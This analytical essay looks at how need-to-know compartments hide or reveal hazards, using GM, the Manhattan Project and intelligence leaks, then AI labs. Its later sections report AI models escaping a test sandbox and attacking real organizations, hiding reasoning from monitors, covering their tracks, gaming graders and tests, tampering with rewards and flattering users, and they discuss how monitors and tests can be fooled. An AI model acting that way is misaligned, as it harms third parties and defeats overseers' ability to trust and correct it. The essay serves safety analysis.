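One of his cases was a collision in January 1968 at Hixon, in the English Midlands, where an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over a level crossing. Eleven people died. Railway engineers knew that a train could arrive 24 seconds after the warning lights came on, and the transporter's crew knew how slowly their load moved. Either group could have seen the danger if it had known what the other knew.

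Turner started from disasters, and people investigating disasters look for missed warnings. His evidence shows that scattered warnings often precede an accident, but it doesn't show how often organizations scatter their warnings without having an accident.

### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took about a decade to combine two facts about its cars: the ignition switch turned too easily, and turning it to Accessory disabled the airbags. GM began selling the Saturn Ion with this switch in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move the switch from Run to Accessory, which cut the engine, the power steering, the power brakes and the module that fired the airbags.

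GM later admitted, in a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), that people at the company knew both facts before the first of these cars went on sale. Some employees understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work with the switch out of Run. Tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch turned with less force than GM's specification required. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway.

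The GM engineers who handled complaints about stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not know that the faulty ignition switch could also disable the airbags. CBS News reported that they treated the switch as a matter of "customer convenience" because they thought a driver could still maneuver a stalled car to the side of the road. GM's board later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told senators that committees kept debating whether a fix was worth its cost because of this misunderstanding. GM closed its first inquiry in March 2005 because no remedy represented "an acceptable business case." It turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

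The engineers could have recognized a danger without knowing about the airbags. A manager on the Cobalt argued that suddenly losing power steering and brakes was a safety problem in itself, but his colleagues disagreed. A writer in the Cleveland Plain Dealer mocked the company for claiming that an accidental engine shutoff had nothing to do with safety.

By then people were dying in these cars. In July 2004, a 37-year-old mother died in an Ion in a crash in which her airbags failed to deploy. A year later, a 16-year-old girl died in Maryland in a Cobalt, and its crash recorder showed that the ignition switch had been in the accessory position. In October 2006, two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin. GM eventually acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have disabled the airbags, and other people have alleged many more.

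### An outsider makes the connection

Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, examined the wreck in which the teenagers had died. He found that the ignition switch was in the Accessory position and the airbags had not deployed. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), he also found five complaints that drivers had sent to federal regulators about Cobalts. In February 2007 he reported that the position of the switch had apparently kept the airbags from deploying. Investigators at Indiana University reached the same conclusion in April and cited a bulletin about the switch that GM had sent to dealers.

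GM had Young's report. Representative Morgan Griffith said at a hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), that the report had sat in the legal department's files for about six years and that only a legal assistant had opened it in that time. The federal safety regulator also asked GM in the spring of 2007 why so many airbags were failing. GM assigned an engineer to track the crashes, but its investigators did nothing further.

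GM's own staff made the connection in the spring of 2012. Engineers were looking for an electrical fault at a salvage yard when one noticed how easily the key turned in an old Cobalt. They sent someone to a bait shop for a fishing scale to measure the force. One engineer then searched GM's records, found the old complaints and the dealer bulletin, and reported the next day that the switch was the probable cause. The information was easy to get once somebody looked for it. In the five years since Young's report, at least five more people had died in Cobalts whose airbags did not deploy.

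The investigators were still puzzled that newer Cobalts seemed unaffected. In April 2006 DeGiorgio had authorized a stiffer switch without giving it a new part number, so the two versions looked the same from outside. When investigators asked him, he said the switch had not changed. According to Fortune (2014), he later testified that he did not remember authorizing the change. Other engineers had received emails that mentioned it, but Valukas told the House committee that the change "meant nothing" to those he could interview, because they did not know about the airbag problem. In 2013 an expert working for a dead driver's family took two switches apart and found the difference. In February 2014 GM announced a recall that grew to more than two million cars.

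### Ignorance and concealment at GM

Valukas found no evidence that anyone had deliberately withheld something they regarded as safety information about the Cobalt. But the manager who oversaw the 2005 dealer bulletin kept the word "stall" out of it to avoid attracting the regulator's attention, so a dealer who searched for that word would not find the bulletin. Only about 430 customers received the key insert it recommended.

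From the spring of 2012, GM concealed a danger that some of its staff understood. It agreed to forfeit $900 million for hiding the defect from the regulator and misleading buyers of used cars.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), an advocacy group, called Valukas's report "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and said it left out documents showing that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. This criticism weakens GM's excuse for ignoring the stalls, but it does not show that the engineers who called the switch a matter of convenience knew how it affected the airbags.

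GM therefore had both kinds of failure without classifying anything. Like the students in the hidden-profile experiments, its staff were free to talk but did not combine what they knew. Valukas blamed a "cabining of responsibility" (quoted in GM Authority, 2014), meaning that people assumed the problem was somebody else's. Investigators of the failures before 9/11 and the Iraq war argued over a similar explanation. Compartments are not necessary for this sort of blindness, although they could make it more likely or harder to correct.

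### What official secrecy adds

Speaking up could be risky at GM too. An employee named Oakley told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. But he could ask questions without breaking a rule, whereas the Manhattan Project's rules made it risky for an engineer even to try to find out whether there was a problem.

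Secrecy also makes it harder to know whom to ask. GM's switch engineers knew that the company had airbag specialists, but staff in the Soviet biological weapons program could not find out where some of their colleagues worked or what they did.

Secret programs probably differ most from GM in lacking outsiders who can find hazards. Young worked from a wreck and from complaints to a public agency, and the family's expert could buy switches and compare them. Newspapers had tested the Cobalt and reported that it stalled. A secret weapons plant has no customers who can sue it, and a rival's engineers cannot take its products apart. But even in the GM case, outsiders supplied the answer seven years before the recall, and nobody inside the company acted on it. Outsiders can discover a danger but may need a court or a regulator to make the organization respond.

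Secrecy also keeps accident records from people who could learn from them, as it did after the reactor accident near Leningrad in 1975. But organizations can fail to learn even from open records. Everyone at NASA was free to read about the Challenger accident, yet the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after managers had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the wing. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia accident report that compared the two disasters.

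In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1995) used American military archives to study how well people learned inside secret nuclear operations and to test two theories. High-reliability theorists believe that organizations can run dangerous technology safely if they build in backups and learn from mistakes. Normal accident theorists believe that complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another will eventually fail, and that people who fear blame learn the wrong lessons. Sagan found a long series of close calls and concluded that the normal accident theorists were mostly right.

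Two false alarms suggest how poorly organizations could pass on a lesson. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. In November 1979, simulated data again appeared on American warning officers' screens and looked like a real Soviet attack.

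Backups could create dangers too. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber there to check whether Soviet missiles had destroyed the base's warning radar. The crash did not cause a nuclear explosion. But if the plane had hit the base and caused one, the explosion could have looked like the attack the crew was there to confirm. To see this danger, someone had to consider bomber crashes and missile warning together.

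Sagan's cases do not isolate the effect of secrecy, because open organizations also have complexity and fear of blame. But they show how long outside scrutiny can take. Young explained the Wisconsin crash within four months, while Sagan was still piecing together events of 1962 about thirty years later.

### A test for blaming compartments

Two questions help to distinguish the effects of compartments from ordinary failure. The first is whether a cleared colleague, or any colleague in an organization without clearances, would have been told the missing fact if they had asked for it. The second is whether anyone had a reason to ask.

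| Case | Would a colleague who asked have been told? | Did anyone have a reason to ask? | Were compartments to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM's engineers and the airbags, 2005 | Almost certainly | Yes, they were deciding whether stalling was dangerous | No, GM had none |
| The restart at Savannah River, 1988 | Yes | Yes, the reaction had not started where predicted | No |
| FBI agents shown the Malaysia photographs, June 2001 | No, they asked and got no useful answer | Yes | Largely |
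| Workers carrying uranium solution at Oak Ridge | Probably not | Not that they knew of | Probably, for the workers |

The answer to the first question must depend on a secrecy rule, or on what cautious employees thought the rule was. When GM's investigators asked DeGiorgio about the switch, he gave a false answer, but no rule required him to do so.

The second question is harder to use because people usually ask when something makes them suspicious, and compartments can hide the thing that would have made them suspicious. If nobody had a reason to ask, an investigator still needs to find out whether secrecy was the cause. Ruth Novak asked about the heat behind the bulkhead and was refused an answer, and an investigator could later discover that refusal. If her drawings had shown only a blank wall, she would not have asked, and the investigator would have found no refusal.

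## What compartments protect, and what wider sharing costs

A program may be right to keep compartments even if they hide some hazards. Defenders of need-to-know point out that vetting sometimes fails. Some of the people a program trusts will be spies or careless, and hackers may break into the accounts of others. Officials cannot tell in advance who these people are, but they can limit how much any one of them could expose. The limit matters most when the information is dangerous in itself. A bomb design or a method for drying anthrax could help anyone who gets it kill people, and a government cannot take it back once it has leaked.

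Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, explains that Groves and other well-informed generals would have said they expected secrecy to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build, not to prevent it forever. By that standard, a compartment has worked if a spy gets only part of the information, even if nobody catches him. This standard is useful for judging the Manhattan Project, whose security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos.

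Defenders of compartments can cite *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to the report, about 200,000 people worked on the wartime American, British and Canadian projects, but only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information. The committee credited this partly to compartments and partly to the fact that most workers lacked the education to understand the main secrets.

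Soviet intelligence also kept its spies apart so that one who was caught could not expose the others. It failed to do this when it had Harry Gold carry secrets out of Los Alamos for both the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass. When Fuchs confessed, he described Gold to the FBI, and Gold's information helped lead agents to Greenglass. A third spy at the laboratory, Ted Hall, used a different courier, so Gold could not testify against him, and prosecutors never charged Hall.

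### What Fuchs could reach

Fuchs is a good test of compartments because he spied under both tight and loose rules. He was born in Germany and came to the United States with the British team in December 1943. After confessing in 1950, he told Michael Perrin, a British official, what he had passed to the Soviets at each stage. An FBI file reproduces Perrin's account.

In New York, Fuchs worked on the theory of gaseous diffusion. He learned that the Americans were building two large plants to separate uranium at "Site X," but he did not know where it was, so he could not tell his courier. He also did not understand why plutonium mattered.

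He learned that when he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. The following February he gave the courier several pages on how to make a bomb. In June 1945 he handed over a full description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and all the important dimensions. He had written it inside the laboratory, where he could check his figures against the files. Even then, he did not know enough about the reactors that produced plutonium to describe them.

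In a review for the London Review of Books, Max Perutz, a scientist who had been interned with Fuchs early in the war, lists 13 topics that Fuchs covered at one meeting. Fuchs identified only one of them, the difficulty of detonating explosives at many points at once, as the specific problem he was working on.

This account depends on Fuchs's memory and honesty, but it suggests that compartments protected secrets where officials enforced them. Stricter rules at Los Alamos would probably have kept him from early work on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, who ran his division, said that Fuchs did not work on that bomb but could read any of its documents. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1990) adds that he attended a secret conference on the bomb in April 1946. Oppenheimer wrote that the British team had access to all reports, even in areas where it did no work, contrary to the need-to-know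 principle.

Keeping the plutonium bomb from Fuchs would probably have been harder. He was one of the theorists working out how to make it explode, and Bethe considered him among the most valuable people in the division. In the extract The National Archives published as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs called giving away the principle of the bomb's design "the worst I have done." Stricter compartments might not have prevented that. They also could not have protected his own work, and in Britain he had at first given the Soviets mainly copies of reports he had written himself.

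The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three other scientists and technicians had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. Szilard had blamed compartments for delaying the American bomb by the same amount. If both were right, secrecy delayed the Americans about as much as the leaks helped the Soviets, but both figures are uncertain. Wellerstein points out that Soviet scientists redid the American work for themselves, and that most of the labor of building a bomb is producing the uranium or plutonium. Bethe gave Fuchs more credit, saying in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1993)* that the Soviets had been "entirely on the wrong track" before Fuchs helped them.

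The same interview suggests that restricting junior staff can be worthwhile too, because a second source can be valuable even if it adds few new facts. Bethe's interviewer, the historian Richard Rhodes, had asked the Soviet weapons designer Yulii Khariton when his team decided to copy the American bomb. Khariton said 1948, once their own work had convinced them that the stolen design was not a trick. Greenglass had little grasp of physics, and the congressional report ranked him as the least effective of the four, but Rhodes thought that his material had helped to corroborate Fuchs's.

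### Three leaks after 2001

After the September 2001 attacks, American agencies put more of their secrets on networks that many cleared people could search, and three large leaks followed.

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. About 250,000 were State Department cables from around the world, which the department had put on a military network so other agencies could use them. Most had nothing to do with Manning's work. The department responded by taking its cable database off that network.

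Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013. Administrators run the machines that store other people's secrets, so they may be able to access far more than their own work requires. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how the NSA then tightened its rules by requiring two authorized people to approve decisions involving sensitive data and by monitoring its staff for unusual behavior.

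The best-documented case is that of Jack Teixeira, who maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From about February 2022 he posted secrets to an online chat group, first as typed text and later as photographs of documents. *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), a report by the Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force, explains that he had access to a Top Secret network so that he could maintain it. This access also let him read the intelligence on the network, which he did not need for his job. On night shifts, his three-person crew mainly answered the telephones and checked the heating and ventilation, and nobody monitored what they printed.

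Many of Teixeira's colleagues assumed that anyone with a clearance and a login could read whatever they found. Someone searching a network does not have to persuade a colleague to share. The 9/11 Commission's plan for wider sharing included checks on requests for further detail. Teixeira's leak is therefore better evidence against wide access without such checks than against the Commission's plan.

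His unit had also encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings, under the slogan "know your why," to help them understand the purpose of their work. Feynman had likewise explained the purpose of the work to the soldiers in his computing group at Los Alamos. The inspector general called the Air Force briefings improper because they contained more than the staff needed and made colleagues less sure when to question someone's need to know. The difference may be that Feynman's soldiers could use the explanation to improve their calculations, while a technician does not need to know troop locations to keep a server running.

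People might have recognized sooner that Teixeira was himself a hazard if they had combined what they knew. Colleagues caught him viewing or using intelligence four times between the summer of 2022 and January 2023. Supervisors twice ordered him to stop, but security officials never got the full story, partly because some people feared the officials would "overreact." Investigators had found negative information during his background check and, as was usual, had not passed it to his unit. The inspector general thought the unit might have acted faster if it had known.

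The Air Force disciplined 15 people, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* reports that the Air Force also improved its security training and began checking whether people with clearances needed particular information.

Removing Teixeira's access to intelligence would have led to almost no missed warnings, because recognizing threats was not his job. The same may be true of many administrators. Manning is a harder case, because an analyst may find something important in a document that nobody thought to send her. Some leaks also benefit the public. Snowden's documents revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorized this.

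### The price of doubling access

The following calculation, like the earlier model of hazard recognition, is only an illustration. Suppose that each person has a 0.1 percent chance of being a leaker, independently of everyone else, and that a leaker gives away everything he can read. If r people can read a fact, the chance that it leaks is

1 − 0.999^r

The chance is 9.5 percent with 100 readers and 18.1 percent with 200. In a program with 1,000 staff, going from 100 to 200 readers means each person holds 20 percent of the facts instead of 10 percent. The earlier model gives the benefit of that change.

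| | 100 readers per fact | 200 readers per fact |
|---|---|---|
| A given fact leaks | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Someone holds both facts behind a two-fact hazard | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Someone holds all the facts behind a three-fact hazard | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Someone holds all the facts behind a five-fact hazard | 1% | 27% |

Doubling access barely raises the chance that someone could spot a hazard that takes two facts to recognize, but it does raise the risk of leaks. If the hazard takes three facts to recognize, doubling access raises the chance that someone could spot it by 37 percentage points and the chance that any given fact leaks by about 9 points.

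Officials do not know in advance which three facts matter, so to get this benefit they have to double the readership of every fact. The program should then expect to lose 18.1 percent of its secrets rather than 9.5 percent. The number of leakers stays the same. With 1,000 staff, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one leaker however the program divides its facts, but each leaker now has access to twice as many facts.

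Even if a person who holds all the necessary facts has only a one in ten chance of noticing the hazard, doubling access helps a great deal when the hazard takes three facts to recognize. The chance that somebody recognizes it rises from 9.5 to 55 percent. When the hazard takes five facts to recognize, the chance rises only from 0.1 to 3 percent, and that increase is smaller than the added risk of a leak.

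Whether these gains justify the added risk of a leak depends on how bad the accident would be compared with the leak, which the model cannot determine. The model also treats all readers alike. A hundred extra administrators would add as much risk of a leak as a hundred safety engineers but would be much less likely to recognize a hazard in a valve.

### Which AI secrets safety staff need to see

AI developers also have secrets that rivals want to steal. The most obvious is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. AI Frontiers notes that the files can take up terabytes, but that a person with unrestricted access could easily copy them.

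Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, have proposed five security levels for advanced AI models. The lowest, SL1, should stop amateur hackers. The highest, SL5, should stop the most capable spy agencies, which may put a thousand people on an attack, recruit insiders, tamper with hardware and study a building's power use for clues. Sella Nevo, the proposal's lead author, told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not require everyone to work in a sealed facility, because most work at AI companies does not involve directly reading the full model's weights.

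Safety staff can therefore do much of their work without being able to steal the weights. They can query a model through a guarded system, and those who study its internal activity can use machines that do not let them copy the files. This separates using a system from taking its contents, which the Air Force failed to do with Teixeira.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with one of its models. The risk of distillation may justify limits on what customers can ask or see, but it is a poor reason to stop employees from sharing information with each other, because rivals get the answers by using the product.

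Test results on biological or cyber misuse can themselves be dangerous. If testers get a model to explain how to make a pathogen more deadly, their record of its answer may be as dangerous as the model. A developer has good reason to restrict that record even among its own staff. But most safety staff need to know only that the model gave such help, how reliably it did so and which safeguards failed, and they can learn this without reading the instructions.

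Restricting the record does little if employees can reproduce its contents. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that AI companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which are designed to comply with any request. An employee with access to one could ask it for the dangerous answer, so the developer also has to control who uses that model and for what.

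The hardest choice is whether to share training methods. To check whether a method rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, a safety researcher has to know how the method works. A rival could use the same details to build a better model, and one person may be able to memorize the important ideas, unlike the weights. Fuchs wrote down equations from memory when he had no documents to hand over.

The congressional report on Fuchs concluded that choosing trustworthy people mattered more than guarding buildings or documents. Choosing them may be difficult for a secret AI project. By one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and American investigators would struggle to check their backgrounds there. The Manhattan Project had the same problem with Fuchs, who had grown up in an enemy country, and accepted Britain's assurance that he was loyal.

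## What is kept apart inside AI projects, and which dangers that could hide

AI developers have begun to keep some secrets from their own staff, but have published little about how. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company had recently limited who knew about each of its "compute multipliers," innovations that make training more efficient. Very few people could leak all of them, though a larger group could leak one. He called this the standard strategy of intelligence agencies. If everyone in a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, he said, he could guarantee that it had both a leaker and a spy.

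OpenAI seems to have gone further. In July 2025 the Financial Times, relying on unnamed people close to the company, described a policy of "information tenting." City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* explains that staff could see or discuss a project only after OpenAI had cleared them for it, and that the policy isolated even senior people from each other and slowed collaboration. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* gives the example of o1, a reasoning model code-named Strawberry, which only cleared employees could discuss in shared offices. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said. OpenAI has since refined the policy. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the company sped up its security measures after DeepSeek released a rival model that January. All three articles summarize the Financial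 Times report, so they amount to one source.

If the remark about everything or nothing is accurate, the tents resembled Los Alamos more than Oak Ridge, because people inside the same tent could talk freely. The tents would then be much more likely to hide a hazard that arose between two projects than one within a single project.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article is evidence of employees' fears rather than of what the rules let them know. Still, since so many people could describe the problem, news of how the models behave must travel fairly widely, whatever the companies do to protect their training methods.

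Much of the relevant information is not public, including whether safety staff can see the training methods that Anthropic restricts. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) acknowledged a "significant information gap" about internal deployment, which is a developer's use of an AI model inside its own organization. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had not told him how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year. Even less is public about state projects, and if a government is secretly training its own advanced models, its need-to-know rules are also secret.

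### Fifteen pairs of facts

The knowledge inside an AI project falls roughly into six parts:

- training: the data a model learns from and the rewards it earns, often by attempting tasks in simulated settings called environments
- internals: the numerical activity inside the model, which researchers try to interpret
- test results
- test infrastructure: the machines, networks and prompts that testers use
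- internal uses: what staff let the model do, and with what permissions
- incidents: reports of things that went wrong.

Any two of these can look harmless separately and alarming together. The table gives one possible danger for each pair.

| Facts to combine | Danger that neither reveals alone |
|---|---|
| Training and internals | A detector of deception finds nothing because training rewarded the model for not setting it off |
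| Training and test results | The model passes because it practiced on similar tests |
| Training and test infrastructure | Training rewarded the model for getting around obstacles, and the test network has a way out |
| Training and internal uses | Staff let a model review code after it learned to cheat on coding tasks |
| Training and incidents | Incidents that look unrelated come from one faulty reward, which will also shape the next model |
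| Internals and test results | The model behaves well only when its internal activity shows that it recognizes a test |
| Internals and test infrastructure | The model recognizes tests by a detail of the test machines that real work lacks |
| Internals and internal uses | Activity linked to deception appears only in one kind of work, such as safety research |
| Internals and incidents | An apparent mistake was deliberate |
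| Test results and test infrastructure | The model failed a dangerous task only because a tool did not work |
| Test results and internal uses | Testers tried the model on short tasks, but staff let it run for days |
| Test results and incidents | The tests cleared the model of exactly what it later did |
| Test infrastructure and internal uses | The faulty barrier around the tests also surrounds the company's working agents |
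| Test infrastructure and incidents | A break-in at another company came from the developer's own tests |
| Internal uses and incidents | Small incidents in separate teams all involve a model that can change the monitoring system |

The second row is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 tests of honesty and it passes 196, a failure rate of 2 percent. She does not know that 150 of the tests resemble tasks from the model's training. It passed all 150 of those and failed four of the other 50, or 8 percent. Her figure is accurate for the full set of tests, but it understates by a factor of four how often the model fails in unfamiliar situations. She cannot correct the estimate without seeing the training data.

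Several other rows have real counterparts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *"We can't trust them completely"* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who suspects that the tests companies publish have not represented how the companies use their models. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model that worked on long tasks, including mathematical research. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to do things its users had not authorized. OpenAI's tests before deployment missed this behavior, which emerged during a limited internal rollout. The company halted access and built new tests from the incidents.

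Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes an example from training. In February 2026 the company noticed that Mythos Preview, a model still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Someone who saw only the model's answers might have thought this was a harmless quirk, but staff who knew that some training tasks did mention a reviewer could see that the model was learning to tailor its work to a grader. They discarded three days of training.

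Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of misconduct, and training on it may teach a model to hide what it is doing. A monitoring team that did not know about the accident would trust the reasoning too much.

To learn how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies, and it tampered with its own rewards. It had misbehaved less before this training. Faulty environments made up a far larger share of its training than they would for a normal model, but the experiment shows that a history of cheating in training can affect how a model behaves in very different work.

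The companies in these examples eventually made the connection, so the examples can't show how often staff miss one. None of the accounts cites a secrecy rule as a cause. Having someone whose job is to combine the facts may matter as much as secrecy rules do. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies disbanding the team but does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says the leaders of this work all report to its head of safety, who would then be the natural person to notice a danger that spans two areas.

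### The test network that was open

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

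In each test, the model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic stated in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But a partner company, Irregular, had supplied an environment whose machines were connected to the internet. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection.

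The models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and obtained login credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. It recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then decided that the target was real and stopped.

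Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic's first automated search had missed that batch of transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents.

Anthropic knew what the prompt said, and Irregular ran the machines. The transcripts recorded the models reaching real systems, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts, automatically and after the fact. The victims presumably had traces of the intrusions too, though the two that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed anything. Ruth Novak's colleague knew how hot his guidance unit ran, but in this case, by the companies' account, nobody knew the missing fact, which was in a network setting and in unread files.

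Anyone at either company who asked whether the machines were sealed off would probably have received an honest answer or prompted somebody to check. Staff had good reason to ask, because the tests consisted of attacks. Irregular reviewed the incidents and blamed "human oversight," according to *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026). Both companies had a stake in how the story was told, and Casar objected that Anthropic would not release its logs. But on the published evidence, compartments were not to blame, and the case looks more like the forgotten helium-3 at Savannah River than the meeting of June 2001.

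Openness between competitors helped uncover the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had published an embarrassing report. If OpenAI had not published it, the tests might have continued on an open network for some time.

The network also explains only part of the incidents. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, it said the models had failed in two ways as well. They interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

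Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model not to access the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. That instruction still applies if the person who wrote it is wrong about whether the model has access.

### The flattering update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. In May OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had scored well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

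The update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Anyone who considered the new reward and the trial results together had reason to discount the results. Training had pushed the model toward answers that users approve of, so their approval in a trial was poor evidence that the answers were good.

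Secrecy played no part in the decision, by OpenAI's account. The people who approved the launch knew about both the testers' unease and the favorable numbers, and trusted the numbers. CIA analysts similarly heard the doubts about Curveball and explained them away. Divided knowledge may have mattered only among the testers. If they did not know about the new reward, telling them might have helped them turn a vague feeling into a specific objection.

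### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in April 2025 that such mistakes would become far more dangerous if a company built AGI in secret. By AGI he means AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, is mostly about keeping outsiders ignorant, but he also predicts more compartmentalization inside companies.

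He assumes that secrecy is the default. He guessed that companies already waited three to nine months before announcing a new capability, and expected leaders to wait longer with AGI for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors or a government shutdown. Later events only partly support him. By November 2026 the public knew that Anthropic and OpenAI had much stronger unreleased models, partly because the companies had used them to produce famous mathematical proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis. But people could not tell from this why the companies thought the models were safe.

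His second premise is that very few people would judge whether the system was trustworthy. He expected a few dozen safety staff to study it and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials to read their reports. The officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak. However, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access like an employee's. That arrangement is voluntary, so a company that wanted more secrecy could presumably end it.

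Kokotajlo then argues that a flawed AI system may simply make mistakes, or it may try to stop people from noticing and fixing the flaw. Once a highly capable system has broad permissions, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic, and he thinks hurried, automated development would produce at least a few. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a "cover story." Sam Manning, also of GovAI, said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to cover their tracks. But Anthropic saw no evidence in its July incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

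Kokotajlo also expects the people in charge to miss such a failure, because they would want to believe that they had not been taking huge risks. The employees who spoke to Mills were alarmed about their own company's work, but several felt that executives had lost touch with the danger, which is closer to what Kokotajlo feared. He admits that publicity would not change who decides, but he hopes that a wider range of people would inform the decision. General Motors had a state trooper's correct explanation of its airbag failures in 2007 and ignored it, so getting decision-makers to use outside information may require a regulator as well as public attention.

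The last premise is that openness does less harm than it seems to. Kokotajlo used to think announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China's government would find out anyway, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. This is the weakest step, because it concerns states with good spies, and other AI companies may have worse ones. Those companies could learn from a published result which line of research works, and wide access to a model would help them copy its abilities by distillation. Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret and concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but nobody has measured how much sooner.

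His remedies include a public explanation of why the company considers its system safe, freedom for employees to criticize that explanation, and monitored access for at least 10,000 outside researchers to every model in internal use. He estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Adding people alone may help less than he suggests. In the earlier model of how often one person holds every fact, giving each person a larger share of the facts raised that frequency far more than adding people did. Ten thousand researchers who can question a model but know nothing about its rewards would still struggle with the dangers in the first five rows of the table.

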